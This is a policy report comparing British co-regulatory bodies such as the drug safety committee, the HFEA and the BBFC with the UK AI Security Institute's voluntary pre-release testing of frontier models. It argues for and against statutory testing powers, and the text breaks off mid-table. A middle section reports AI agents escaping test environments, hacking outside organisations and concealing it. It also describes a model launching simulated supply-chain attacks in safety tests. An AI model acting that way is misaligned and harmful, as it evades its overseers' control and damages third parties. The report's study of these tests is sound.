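# Lessons from British co-regulatory bodies for statutory frontier AI testing agencies

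## What is co-regulation, and which British bodies moved from voluntary to legal status?

Co-regulation is a system in which companies and public authorities jointly run a scheme to regulate an industry, and the authorities keep legal powers in reserve. It falls between self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules without legal backing, and statutory regulation, in which Parliament, ministers or a regulator set the rules and a public authority enforces them.

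Britain has used all three, sometimes on the same industry at different dates. Checks on new medicines, pesticides, fertility clinics, genetic engineering, takeover bids, videos, on-demand television and premium-rate phone lines all began as voluntary and later gained legal force. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most capable AI models before release, but as of December 2026 it can do so only if the developer agrees. The history of the older bodies offers some evidence of how making these tests compulsory might affect developers' cooperation.

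### Ofcom's definitions

The most usable British account of these terms comes from Ofcom, the Office of Communications, an independent public authority that answers to Parliament. Ofcom regulates telecoms, broadcasting, video-on-demand, online services, post and the radio spectrum (*The Office of Communications Annual Report and Accounts*, 2026). It has had to think harder about self-regulation than most regulators because the Communications Act 2003 requires it to consider whether an industry scheme could do part of its job.

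Ofcom's *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008) defines self-regulation as a scheme that an industry runs collectively "without formal oversight from government or regulator". General law still applies to the companies, but there is no specific legal power to enforce the scheme's rules. Under statutory regulation, the law or the regulator sets both the aims and the detailed requirements, and public authorities enforce them. Co-regulation combines the two, with "public authorities and industry collectively administering a solution to an identified issue". The government or a regulator typically also holds backstop powers, which are legal powers it can use when the front-line body's own measures fail.

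A voluntary scheme is one that companies choose to join and can leave without breaking the law. The term is broader than self-regulation because a government can also run a voluntary scheme. A body has a statutory footing when an Act of Parliament or regulations establish it or set out its duties or powers.

These categories overlap in practice, and Ofcom preferred to speak of a continuum. Its own research found that most self-regulatory schemes had started at least partly because companies feared legislation, so early cooperation was often not entirely free. Drug companies, for example, agreed to cooperate on safety knowing that a bill might follow. In April 1963 Lord Newton told the House of Lords that ministers would appoint a voluntary committee on drug safety, and that the companies had promised to cooperate. In the same answer, recorded in Hansard (1963), the official record of Parliament,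 he announced that the Government was reviewing drug law with a view to legislation.

### The incentive test

Ofcom's 2008 principles are based on the idea that industry schemes work best when what is profitable for companies also serves the public. Ofcom asks five questions to check whether this is true in a given case.

1. Do the companies, taken together, want the problem solved?
2. Would the solution they are likely to choose serve citizens and consumers?
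3. Would some companies gain by staying out?
4. Would some join and then cheat, living off the good name of the rest?
5. Can the industry agree on clear, simple objectives?

On the first question, Ofcom looks for a real commercial incentive and gives little weight to companies' public declarations. If the answers are good, self-regulation may be enough. If companies share an interest in a solution but some would profit from opting out or cheating, legal powers can correct this, and co-regulation is the natural choice. Where even that would fail, Ofcom turns to statutory regulation. Ofcom (2012) summarised the rule in its review of on-demand television regulation, saying that the less companies' interests match the aims of regulation, the stronger the statutory backstop probably needs to be.

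The 2008 document illustrates the test with examples. Mobile phone operators had agreed to keep adult content away from children, and Ofcom judged the scheme effective because the operators' interests matched the public's and every relevant supplier took part. When the trade body for commercial radio offered an industry-led scheme for local programming, Ofcom could see no obvious link between a station's profits and its listeners' need for local content, so it declined to take the idea further.

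A third example shows that the severity of a possible failure matters as well as incentives, although none of the five questions covers it. A trade body for internet telephone companies suggested loosening a mandatory code of practice. Ofcom thought an industry scheme might one day handle the information that companies give to customers, but it did not want one handling access to the emergency services, because a failure there could do serious harm.

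Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation were sceptical of the whole approach. Voice of the Listener and the Viewer, an audience group, argued that incentives depend on market conditions and may not last, so Ofcom should keep backstop powers in all but the most exceptional circumstances. Ofcom agreed that incentives can change and responded with periodic reviews. The case of on-demand television supports the group's concern. In 2012 Ofcom found the companies' interests close enough to the public's to support co-regulation "for the time being", but it has since taken over the work itself.

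Ofcom added eleven good-practice criteria for designing a scheme, several of which bear on whether a regulator can work without compulsion. Members should make up a very high proportion of the traders in the market, or serve the vast majority of consumers. They should disclose enough information for others to monitor them. The scheme also needs penalties that give companies a reason to comply, and a budget based on the work required rather than on what companies are willing to pay.

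### Three routes to legal status

British bodies have moved from consent to law by replacement, by designation and by absorption.

Replacement means that Parliament creates a statutory system and the voluntary body closes, as happened with medicines. The public learned of the devastating effects of thalidomide in 1962, and from the beginning of 1964 a Committee on Safety of Drugs examined new drugs with the manufacturers' consent. In the *Medicines Bill* debate recorded in Hansard, the health minister, Kenneth Robinson, said the new system would require a certificate before a clinical trial and a licence before marketing. The bill became the Medicines Act 1968. Sir Keith Joseph later told the Commons that the statutory committee that took over had the same members as the voluntary one (Hansard, 1971), so the break was less sharp than "replacement" suggests.

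Regulation of fertility treatment also moved from voluntary to statutory. The Medical Research Council, which funds research, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded a Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985. An archive catalogue entry, AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, describes it as an interim measure until legislation arrived. Legislation in 1990 created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and HFEA's *IVF is 40* recounts how it succeeded the voluntary body.

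Pesticides and genetic engineering fit the pattern more loosely. Regulations replaced a voluntary pesticides scheme on 6 October 1986 (Hansard, 1987), and from that day users could apply only approved products (Hansard, 1988). In genetic engineering, a Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group began examining laboratories' proposals in 1976. Regulations were still being prepared in June 1978, when an MP complained that they would require only notification of intended work (Hansard, 1978). In 1984 the Government abolished the group and moved its work to a committee under the Health and Safety Commission. Part of the reason, according to Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*, was that experts had come to think the physical hazards were real but smaller than they had feared.

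Designation is the formal act by which a minister or regulator gives legal functions to an existing body. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) had rated cinema films for some seventy years when public alarm over violent videos grew in 1982. It offered voluntary ratings for videos, but smaller distributors ignored them. According to BBFC's *The Video Recordings Act*, an Act of 1984 then required a rating for almost every video, and the Board became the designated rating authority. On 18 March 2010, Ofcom similarly designated an industry body, the Association (later Authority) for Television On Demand (ATVOD), to regulate on-demand programme services.

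The Panel on Takeovers and Mergers is comparable to these two, although no minister designated it. Since 1968 it had administered a non-statutory code whose main purpose, according to the Panel, is to ensure fair treatment for shareholders in takeover targets. The *Companies Act 2006* gave the Panel power to make rules, demand information and impose sanctions, and left it considerable freedom over its constitution.

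Absorption means that a public regulator takes over the work of the front-line body. The clearest case is premium-rate services, such as television votes and text donations, which people pay for through their phone bill (Ofcom, 2025). Their regulator started as a self-regulatory committee. It became a co-regulator once the telecoms regulator at the time held backstop powers over the market, and it later worked under the Communications Act 2003. Ofcom's *The future regulation of phone-paid services* sets out how, on 1 February 2025, Ofcom's own rules replaced the industry code and Ofcom took over daily enforcement. ATVOD was also absorbed, after a period as a designated body, so a single industry can take more than one of these routes.

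| Case | Voluntary stage | Legal stage | What the body checked | Check before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Committee on Safety of Drugs, from 1964 | Medicines Act 1968; statutory committee at work by October 1971 | Toxicity tests and clinical trials of new drugs | Yes, before trials and again before general use |
| Pesticides | Pesticides Safety Precautions Scheme, until 1986 | Control of Pesticides Regulations 1986 | Safety of pesticide products | Yes; the law permits only approved products |
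| Fertility treatment | Voluntary Licensing Authority, from 1985 | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 | Clinics and embryo research projects | Partly; the licence covers a clinic or project, not each treatment |
| Genetic engineering | Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, from 1976 | Notification regulations of 1978; new committee in 1984 | Laboratories' proposals for experiments | Yes, before the work began |
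| Takeovers | Takeover Panel, from 1968 | Companies Act 2006 | Conduct of bids | No product to release; the Panel supervises a bid as it runs |
| Videos | BBFC ratings, after 1982 | Video Recordings Act 1984; compulsory ratings from 1985 | Content of recordings | Yes |
| On-demand television | ATVOD, before 2010 | Designation in March 2010; Ofcom later took over | Content and accessibility of services | No; companies gave notice of a service, not of each programme |
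| Premium-rate calls | Self-regulatory committee | Co-regulation under the Communications Act 2003; Ofcom from February 2025 | Fairness and conduct of services | No |

The rows on medicines, pesticides, videos and genetic engineering are more relevant to testing AI models, because they involved checks before a product was released or an experiment began. Takeovers, on-demand television and premium-rate calls are more useful as examples of how a regulator keeps or loses an industry's goodwill.

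Several of these voluntary bodies were also not co-regulators in the strict sense. Health ministers appointed the Committee on Safety of Drugs, so it was not self-regulation by the drug industry. It also had no legal powers behind it, so it did not meet Ofcom's usual description of co-regulation. The government also created the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group. Its first members, whom the education secretary named in Hansard (1976), were mostly scientists, with a few people from companies such as ICI and Beechams. Both bodies were government-appointed voluntary schemes. AISI is one too, so in this respect it resembles the drug safety committee of 1964 more closely than it resembles ATVOD, despite ATVOD's more modern subject.

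### Frontier models and pre-deployment evaluation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its release. Testers might measure how well the model performs tasks that would help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They also try to get it to comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. For this they need access before the public has it, and often information that only the developer holds. Testing before release matters most for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that make up the trained system) and the developer cannot recall the copies. Videotapes posed a similar problem earlier. Before 1984, prosecutors could act against an obscene video only after its release,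 when, as the BBFC points out, many copies were already in people's homes.

### What to ask of each case, and how far to trust the answers

Three questions about the British bodies also matter for a statutory AI testing agency. Did companies keep cooperating once the regulator had legal backing? What information did the regulator gain or lose? How did it deal with non-participants, meaning companies in the same business that had not joined the scheme or refused to follow it?

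An information power is a legal right to demand documents, data, answers or access. A confidentiality duty is a legal ban on disclosing what companies have handed over, and it may do as much as an information power to make companies candid. Voluntary bodies also had difficulty with companies that did not take part. The small video distributors of the early 1980s are the clearest example, but the voluntary bodies for insurance sales and the newspaper press had the same problem.

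The table covers only eight or ten cases, chosen with hindsight, and it leaves out the many schemes that stayed voluntary. In 2008, for example, Ofcom cited the Internet Watch Foundation, an industry body that gets images of child abuse taken offline, and the mobile operators' scheme as successes of self-regulation. If schemes that work well tend to stay voluntary, the table over-represents those in which relying on consent had already caused problems. Ofcom has also moved regulation in the opposite direction, shifting television advertising from full statutory regulation to co-regulation under the Advertising Standards Authority.

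The reasons for legal change differ so much that simple before-and-after comparisons are risky. European directives prompted the laws on takeovers and on-demand television, regardless of how well the voluntary arrangements worked. For premium-rate calls, Ofcom lists removing the regulator as one of the ways it has reduced burdens on industry, and estimates a saving of £6.7 million over five years. If companies behaved differently after these changes, the new legal powers may not have been the cause.

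Much of the testimony also comes from people with a stake in what they describe. When Robinson moved the bill to replace the voluntary drug committee, he told the Commons that the committee had the industry's full support, but a minister in that position has good reason to describe relations as warm. The cases are better evidence that something can happen, such as an industry cooperating after regulation becomes compulsory, than of how often it happens.

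## What access do Britain's AI testers have today, and who can take it away?

Most of the developers whose consent AISI needs are American. AISI can therefore lose access if a company changes its mind, or if the US government asks the company to hold a model back. The White House made such a request in September 2026, and AISI had no legal means of objecting.

### What AISI does

The British government set up AISI after hosting the first major AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. AISI's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, described learning what new models can do as a first step and said the findings would inform Britain's regulatory framework. So from the start, voluntary testing was supposed to lead to rules of some kind.

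The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department. It has no statute of its own, so ministers could presumably reorganise or close it without asking Parliament. Its *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, put its technical team at more than 30 researchers. By then AISI had also announced a San Francisco office and made its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use. In February 2025 it changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name, which it described as a shift to a more focused remit. Its budget is about £80 million a year, and Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

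AISI's early access was patchy. Developers had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release, but in May 2024 a Commons committee was worried by reports that AISI could not get some models in time, according to Computer Weekly. Access seems to have improved after that. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister and now the AI minister, told Parliament that AISI had tested over 30 models from leading companies, and that it also assesses models' safeguards and suggests fixes to the developers (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The figure is decent evidence that consent can produce a lot of testing. It is weaker evidence about testing before release, because AISI examines models both before and after release, and the figure leaves out any requests that developers refused.

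The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of its findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* pooled two years of results on AI abilities that matter for national security and public safety. Ministers intended the report to inform policy and guide work with developers, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI also publishes reports on single models, which reveal more about the access it gets.

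### What developers let it see

Testers can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send the model prompts and read its replies, much as a customer would. White-box access lets them examine the model's parameters and internal workings, and grey-box access falls between the two. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, testers and governments adopt these terms so that everyone knows what an offer of "access" includes.

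In recent tests of OpenAI's models, AISI had more access than a customer gets. Companies use separate programs called classifiers to detect and block dangerous requests to their models or dangerous actions by them. AISI ran its tests with the cyberattack classifiers turned off. This lets testers measure what a model will attempt without those safeguards, which matters if somebody later finds a way around them or steals the model.

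Testers need the developer's help to do this when a model runs on the developer's own computers. A law that gave AISI only an ordinary customer's access would therefore give it less than it already gets by consent. Any legal right to test would have to specify the version of the model, the state of its safeguards and probably the time allowed, and a reluctant company could dispute each of these.

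### The test of GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, several AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did things their operators had not intended. The most serious case came during an internal OpenAI evaluation in July. The agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal it, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also admitted that its agents had escaped test environments and breached outside organisations, according to Kelly, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

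AISI tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release to see whether it would behave in the same way. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the design. With the cyber classifiers off, testers asked the model to complete a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it went after targets outside the exercise. A tool called Petri used other language models to simulate the whole scenario, including the results of each action, so Astra never touched a real system.

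GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software to reach everyone who installs it. Astra created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. It carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

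The 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use, because AISI built the scenarios to resemble the summer's incidents and removed the protection that customers' versions have. A model may also behave differently in a simulation than on a real network. The comparison with the older models is more informative, and Astra did worse than they did.

The latest test published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that the underlying skill is growing as well. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a practice network for attackers and defenders. Its designers planted no way in, and the network had been through a security review. Both Astra models still solved it, again with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 and called Zero Energy its hardest range to date.

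### What AISI cannot do

Nobody had to act on these findings. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If the results had been much worse, AISI could have warned OpenAI, ministers and the public, but it could not have delayed the release. It also has no right to see a model. When Narayan addressed developers on 12 October, he could only appeal to them: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

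Incident reporting depends on goodwill too. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic admitted to its own agents' escapes, but Britain had no general rule requiring either company to tell AISI. AISI might never hear of a similar escape if the developer kept quiet. Companies have less reason to be open when an agent misbehaves inside their own network than when an outside victim could expose them.

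AISI's accountability to Parliament has also been a little loose. In a letter of 7 September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then proposed a date during the conference recess, when MPs would be away. AISI did give evidence in October, on the day the committee opened an inquiry into AI safety.

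### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

AISI had begun to lose access before the White House's request became public. Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 9 September 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the British testers. AISI had received the previous version, Mythos 5, when it launched in April. Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected American organisations after a US government review, yet AISI could still test it, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

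The US government can probably take away AISI's access to new models. On 24 September, Politico, citing a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House was weighing cybersecurity risks after the recent incidents. The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

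The official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, partly because the developers were American companies. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or American testers had finished with Astra first. Anthropic said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

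On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give the British government early access without coming into conflict with the White House. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

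The usual figure of 17 days understates the interruption because it counts only the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing it first by 9 September at the latest, so for that company's newest model the interruption lasted more than a month. Politico reported that developers were asked to let American testers go before AISI, while the Telegraph reported that they were asked not to share models with AISI before release at all. The difference may be small in practice, because if a developer releases a model as soon as the American review ends, AISI can't test it before deployment.

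As far as these reports show, the White House made a request, not an order, but Anthropic appears to have complied. It had good reason to take a request seriously. In June Washington had imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, which cut off foreign users, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July. In effect, the United States had a backstop power that it had recently used, and Britain had none, so a company had much more to lose by disappointing Washington when the two governments' wishes conflicted.

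None of the older British bodies had quite this problem. Drug companies and video distributors could resist the regulator, but no foreign government had its own claim on their products. The Next Web quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, who called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". He thinks a British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than another two years "is unserious". He may prove right, but the White House backed down within weeks and AISI has since published results on GPT-6.2 Astra, which is some evidence against his view. The European Union was in no better position. Its cybersecurity agency spent months in talks before it could test Mythos 5, and it did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

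### The law that ministers promised

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that year made a similar commitment. Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, said Labour would make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. In January 2025 ministers agreed with a Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on proposals shortly (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a bill being drafted to address public safety risks from frontier models.

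ControlAI, which campaigns for AISI to become a statutory body, says the government also promised this in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Parliament could write AISI's existence and duties into law, which would protect it from being quietly closed, without giving it any right to demand a model. Kyle's pledge went further, because binding commitments would place obligations on the companies.

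No bill followed. In September 2026 the Guardian reported that plans for compulsory testing had lapsed while Keir Starmer was prime minister. The closest thing to a new power is in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about harms from illegal AI-generated content. Rough notes that ministers had not used this power by October 2026. It does not seem to have been intended for frontier testing.

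The incidents of the summer reopened the question. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out putting it on a statutory footing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). On 4 September the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan about incident reporting and whether voluntary commitments were enough, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) discussed testing by regulators before a product reaches the market, in its chapter on the problems with existing protections. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told another committee in a reply that the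 government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

When Politico's story broke the next day, then, ministers had committed themselves to nothing. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported on 11 October that they were preparing tougher security measures, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced them the following day. The main ones were:

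- more use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems, after two pilots had helped to find and fix over 1,000;
- possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including systems that evade human control;
- work on how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses;
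- planning for a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

Reporting rules would fill a gap if they applied to developers. The announcement leaves that open, because it promises to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". None of these measures would give AISI a right to test models.

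The Acts on medicines and fertility treatment each took about five years to arrive, and AISI is only three years old, so slow progress alone does not show that a law will never come. Unlike in those cases, ministers have already promised legislation on frontier AI and then let it drop. If companies join voluntary schemes partly because they fear legislation, that fear will weaken each time a promised law fails to appear. Still, AISI had tested its 30 models by April 2026 with no bill in sight, so developers must have another reason to cooperate, perhaps the free expert testing.

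### The committee's ten gaps

The most detailed parliamentary case for legal powers is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, only five weeks after the inquiry behind it opened. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs first heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain the safety concerns that led them to leave. They then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before hearing from AISI and government officials.

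The committee praised AISI's work but wrote that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". Nor does it guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
2. No statutory power exists to obtain access to models.
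3. Nobody independent verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls are too weak on training, on containment and on the use of models inside a company before release.
5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They need not report incidents.
7. Public authorities lack powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for irreversible releases, a particular concern with open-weight models.
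9. People harmed by AI lack adequate means of redress, and the rules on liability are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

A power to obtain models would deal with what went wrong in September, at least where the developer could lawfully comply, but it would not address most of this list. With that power, AISI could have insisted on testing GPT-6 Astra but would still have had no say over its release. The Medicines Act linked access to release, because a company that needed a licence had a strong reason to bring its data to the regulator. If developers had to show evidence of safety before release, testers would probably get access with little need to demand it separately.

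The committee also wrote that AISI "is not a regulator", that its work has depended on voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract talent, and that Britain must protect and strengthen both. It added that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. These points favour keeping AISI as the expert tester and giving someone else the power to compel or forbid. ControlAI instead wants AISI itself to become an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards, which would be close to the designation of the film classifiers.

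Separating testing from regulation also creates a difficulty. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint that AISI has world-class technical skill but is disconnected from regulatory action. A separate regulator would need AISI's results. If AISI shared them, developers would have much the same reason to be guarded as if AISI were the regulator. If it didn't, the regulator would have to build a second testing team in a field where few people can do the work. A confidentiality duty with narrow exceptions might reduce the problem, but somebody would have to decide which test results were serious enough to share.

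The committee did not think domestic powers would be enough. It proposed combining five approaches: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention on AI safety. It wants Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue the convention, partly because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if the American government again wanted a model held back from British testers, the developer might launch it in Britain later or not at all.

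## Did companies keep cooperating when voluntary checks on medicines and fertility treatment became law?

Drug companies kept cooperating and submitting new medicines after a statutory committee replaced the voluntary one in September 1971. Hartley and Maynard (1982), in *The Costs and Benefits of Regulating New Product Development in the UK*, surveyed the industry nine years after the change. They found it unhappy about delays and paperwork, but no company wanted to abolish the new system. Some historians think the regulator was too accommodating and kept the companies' goodwill partly at patients' expense. Fertility clinics moved from a voluntary licence to a compulsory one in 1991.

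### How the Dunlop Committee worked

The Committee on Safety of Drugs, usually called the Dunlop Committee after its first chairman, Sir Derrick Dunlop, could not stop a company from selling a drug. It relied on a promise from two trade associations, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry and the Proprietary Association of Great Britain, that their members would seek and follow its advice before starting clinical trials of a new drug or marketing it.

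A company sent the committee what it knew about a drug's chemistry, its effects on the body and its toxicity in animals and people. The committee advised first on whether trials could begin and later on whether the drug could go on sale. Doctors then reported suspected side effects on prepaid yellow cards, about 1,000 of which arrived each month in 1964. At the end of 1965 the whole operation had only six doctors, three pharmacists and a modest administrative staff, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* (Olszynko-Gryn, Bjørvik and colleagues, 2018).

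The best description of how the voluntary body worked is the Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970), a polemic against the coming law by an admirer of the body. It reported that most of the full-time doctors on the staff had worked in the drug industry at some point. According to the article, a doctor who disliked something in a submission rang the company's medical director and said so, without waiting for the next meeting or sending an official letter. The final decision on marketing took less than three months on average, which the writer thought much faster than any comparable system abroad. Companies' own records roughly confirm that figure. Hartley and Maynard found an average of 3.4 months between an application to market and approval for 12 drugs from the voluntary period.

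The Spectator said companies cooperated because they knew the government would legislate if they defied the committee. That probably explains much of their behaviour in 1964, but less of it later. Once the Medicines Act became law in October 1968, companies could no longer hope to prevent legislation, yet they kept submitting drugs to the voluntary committee for almost three more years. It received 791 submissions in 1968, 848 in 1969 and 714 in 1970, according to figures that Sir Keith Joseph, the social services secretary, gave Parliament (Hansard, 1972). Companies presumably saw some value in quick, informal advice from respected doctors, since they wanted other doctors to prescribe their products. They also knew that they would be dealing with much the same experts once the Act took effect.

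Joseph said that companies had accepted every recommendation the voluntary committee and its successor had made over the previous five years about drugs already on sale. These included restrictions on the sale of some products, warnings on others and changes to the conditions doctors should use them to treat. Companies also withdrew a number of products after informal talks with the committee's staff, although nobody had kept a count. But neither committee had recommended taking any product referred to it off the market completely, so the record does not show whether companies would have accepted the formal recommendation that would have cost them most. Joseph's answer gives no figure for refusals before marketing, and outsiders could not easily have compiled one because the voluntary committee did not customarily name the drugs it examined.

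The promise covered only members of the two associations. A company that belonged to neither could lawfully sell a new drug without showing it to anyone. Critics at the time pointed this out, and added that nobody licensed drug factories or inspected them regularly. Some later evidence supports them. When Hartley and Maynard asked companies in 1980 whether the Act had made patients safer, five said it had, either by protecting patients from firms that could not test their products properly or by forcing less reputable firms to meet a minimum standard. Established companies tend to think poorly of their smaller rivals, but these firms had many complaints about the Act and no obvious reason to invent a benefit for it.

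### Why the committee asked for a law

Sir Hugh Linstead, an MP, and a Mr Grosset, both members of the group that designed the voluntary scheme, signed a note of dissent. They argued that a voluntary scheme would not meet the need and that drug law required a thorough overhaul. The government replied that it did not expect the scheme to be ineffective, and that safety checks should not wait for the legislation it was already considering (Hansard, 1963).

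The committee's own experience suggested that the dissenters were wrong about the large companies. In its annual report for 1965, the committee wrote that its lack of statutory powers had not hampered it because manufacturers had cooperated. It still wanted legislation to make the arrangements permanent. According to Hansard, Kenneth Robinson, the health minister, quoted this to the Commons when he introduced the Medicines Bill.

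This request was unusual, since most regulators ask for powers after a company has defied them. The committee seems to have worried less about defiance than about whether the voluntary arrangement would last, because a promise from two trade associations holds only as long as the associations and their members choose to honour it. It wanted legal backing on condition that it could keep its way of working, and it welcomed Robinson's assurance that the law would leave room for flexibility and professional judgement.

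According to The Spectator, Robinson had attacked the voluntary scheme in opposition and felt bound to replace it once in office, even though it had succeeded. He later took a more favourable view, telling the Commons that a Medicines Bill introduced four years earlier, without the committee's experience, would not have been as good. That seems plausible, because the actual bill kept the committee's two checkpoints, before trials and before marketing, and added legal force, factory licences and a right to be heard.

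### What the Medicines Act changed

The Act required a certificate for trials on patients, a product licence for selling a drug, and licences for the premises and processes of manufacturers and wholesalers. Ministers formally granted all of these, and the expert Committee on Safety of Medicines advised them on new drugs. Early studies on healthy volunteers remained the manufacturer's responsibility, so a company could still learn how the human body handled a new substance before it approached the regulator.

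Much of Robinson's speech dealt with protections for companies. The licensing authority could not refuse a licence because of a drug's price. It was not meant to ask whether a drug worked better than its rivals, only whether it was safe enough for its purpose, well made and supported by evidence. If officials were inclined to refuse, they had to go through several steps:

1. They consulted the expert committee, which had to warn the company and hear its case before advising against a licence.
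2. If the committee still advised refusal, the company had 28 days to say that it would contest the advice. A higher advisory body, the Medicines Commission, then considered its arguments.
3. If ministers wanted to depart from the experts' advice, they had to offer the company a further hearing.
4. They had to give their reasons for a refusal. After that the company could go to court only on the ground that they had exceeded their powers or broken the required procedure.

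A company with a doubtful drug therefore had more formal rights under the Act than under the voluntary scheme, when a telephone call might have settled the matter. These rights probably helped to make the Act acceptable, but they also slowed the system, because every step took time and produced documents.

The government was even more accommodating about older drugs. Reviewing every existing product before the Act took effect would have been impossible, so the roughly 36,000 on the market when licensing began automatically received "licences of right". In 1975 the government set up a separate committee to review their safety, quality and efficacy, and it finished in 1990, nearly two decades after licensing began. Companies could keep selling their existing products, which removed the industry's most obvious reason to resist. But it also meant that for years the law did little about drugs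 that nobody had examined when they first came out.

Section 118 of the Act made it an offence to disclose information that a company had supplied under the Act, except in the course of duty. Joseph explained in Hansard (1972) that this bound committee members even after they had left. Under the voluntary scheme, confidentiality had been a matter of custom, and the scheme itself would have given little protection to a company whose secrets leaked. In this respect, companies were safer dealing with the statutory body.

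This explanation came from an exchange in which an MP, Laurie Pavitt, asked whether committee members would face the same restrictions as civil servants on later taking paid posts with drug companies. Joseph said no, and pointed to section 118. That section's ban on passing on secrets protected companies from each other, but it did not address the possibility that an adviser might go easy on a company that could later offer him work.

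### What happened to submissions

The number of new submissions fell by almost half when licensing began. The monthly averages below come from Joseph's figures.

| Period | Receiving committee | Submissions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Voluntary | 791 | 66 |
| 1969 | Voluntary | 848 | 71 |
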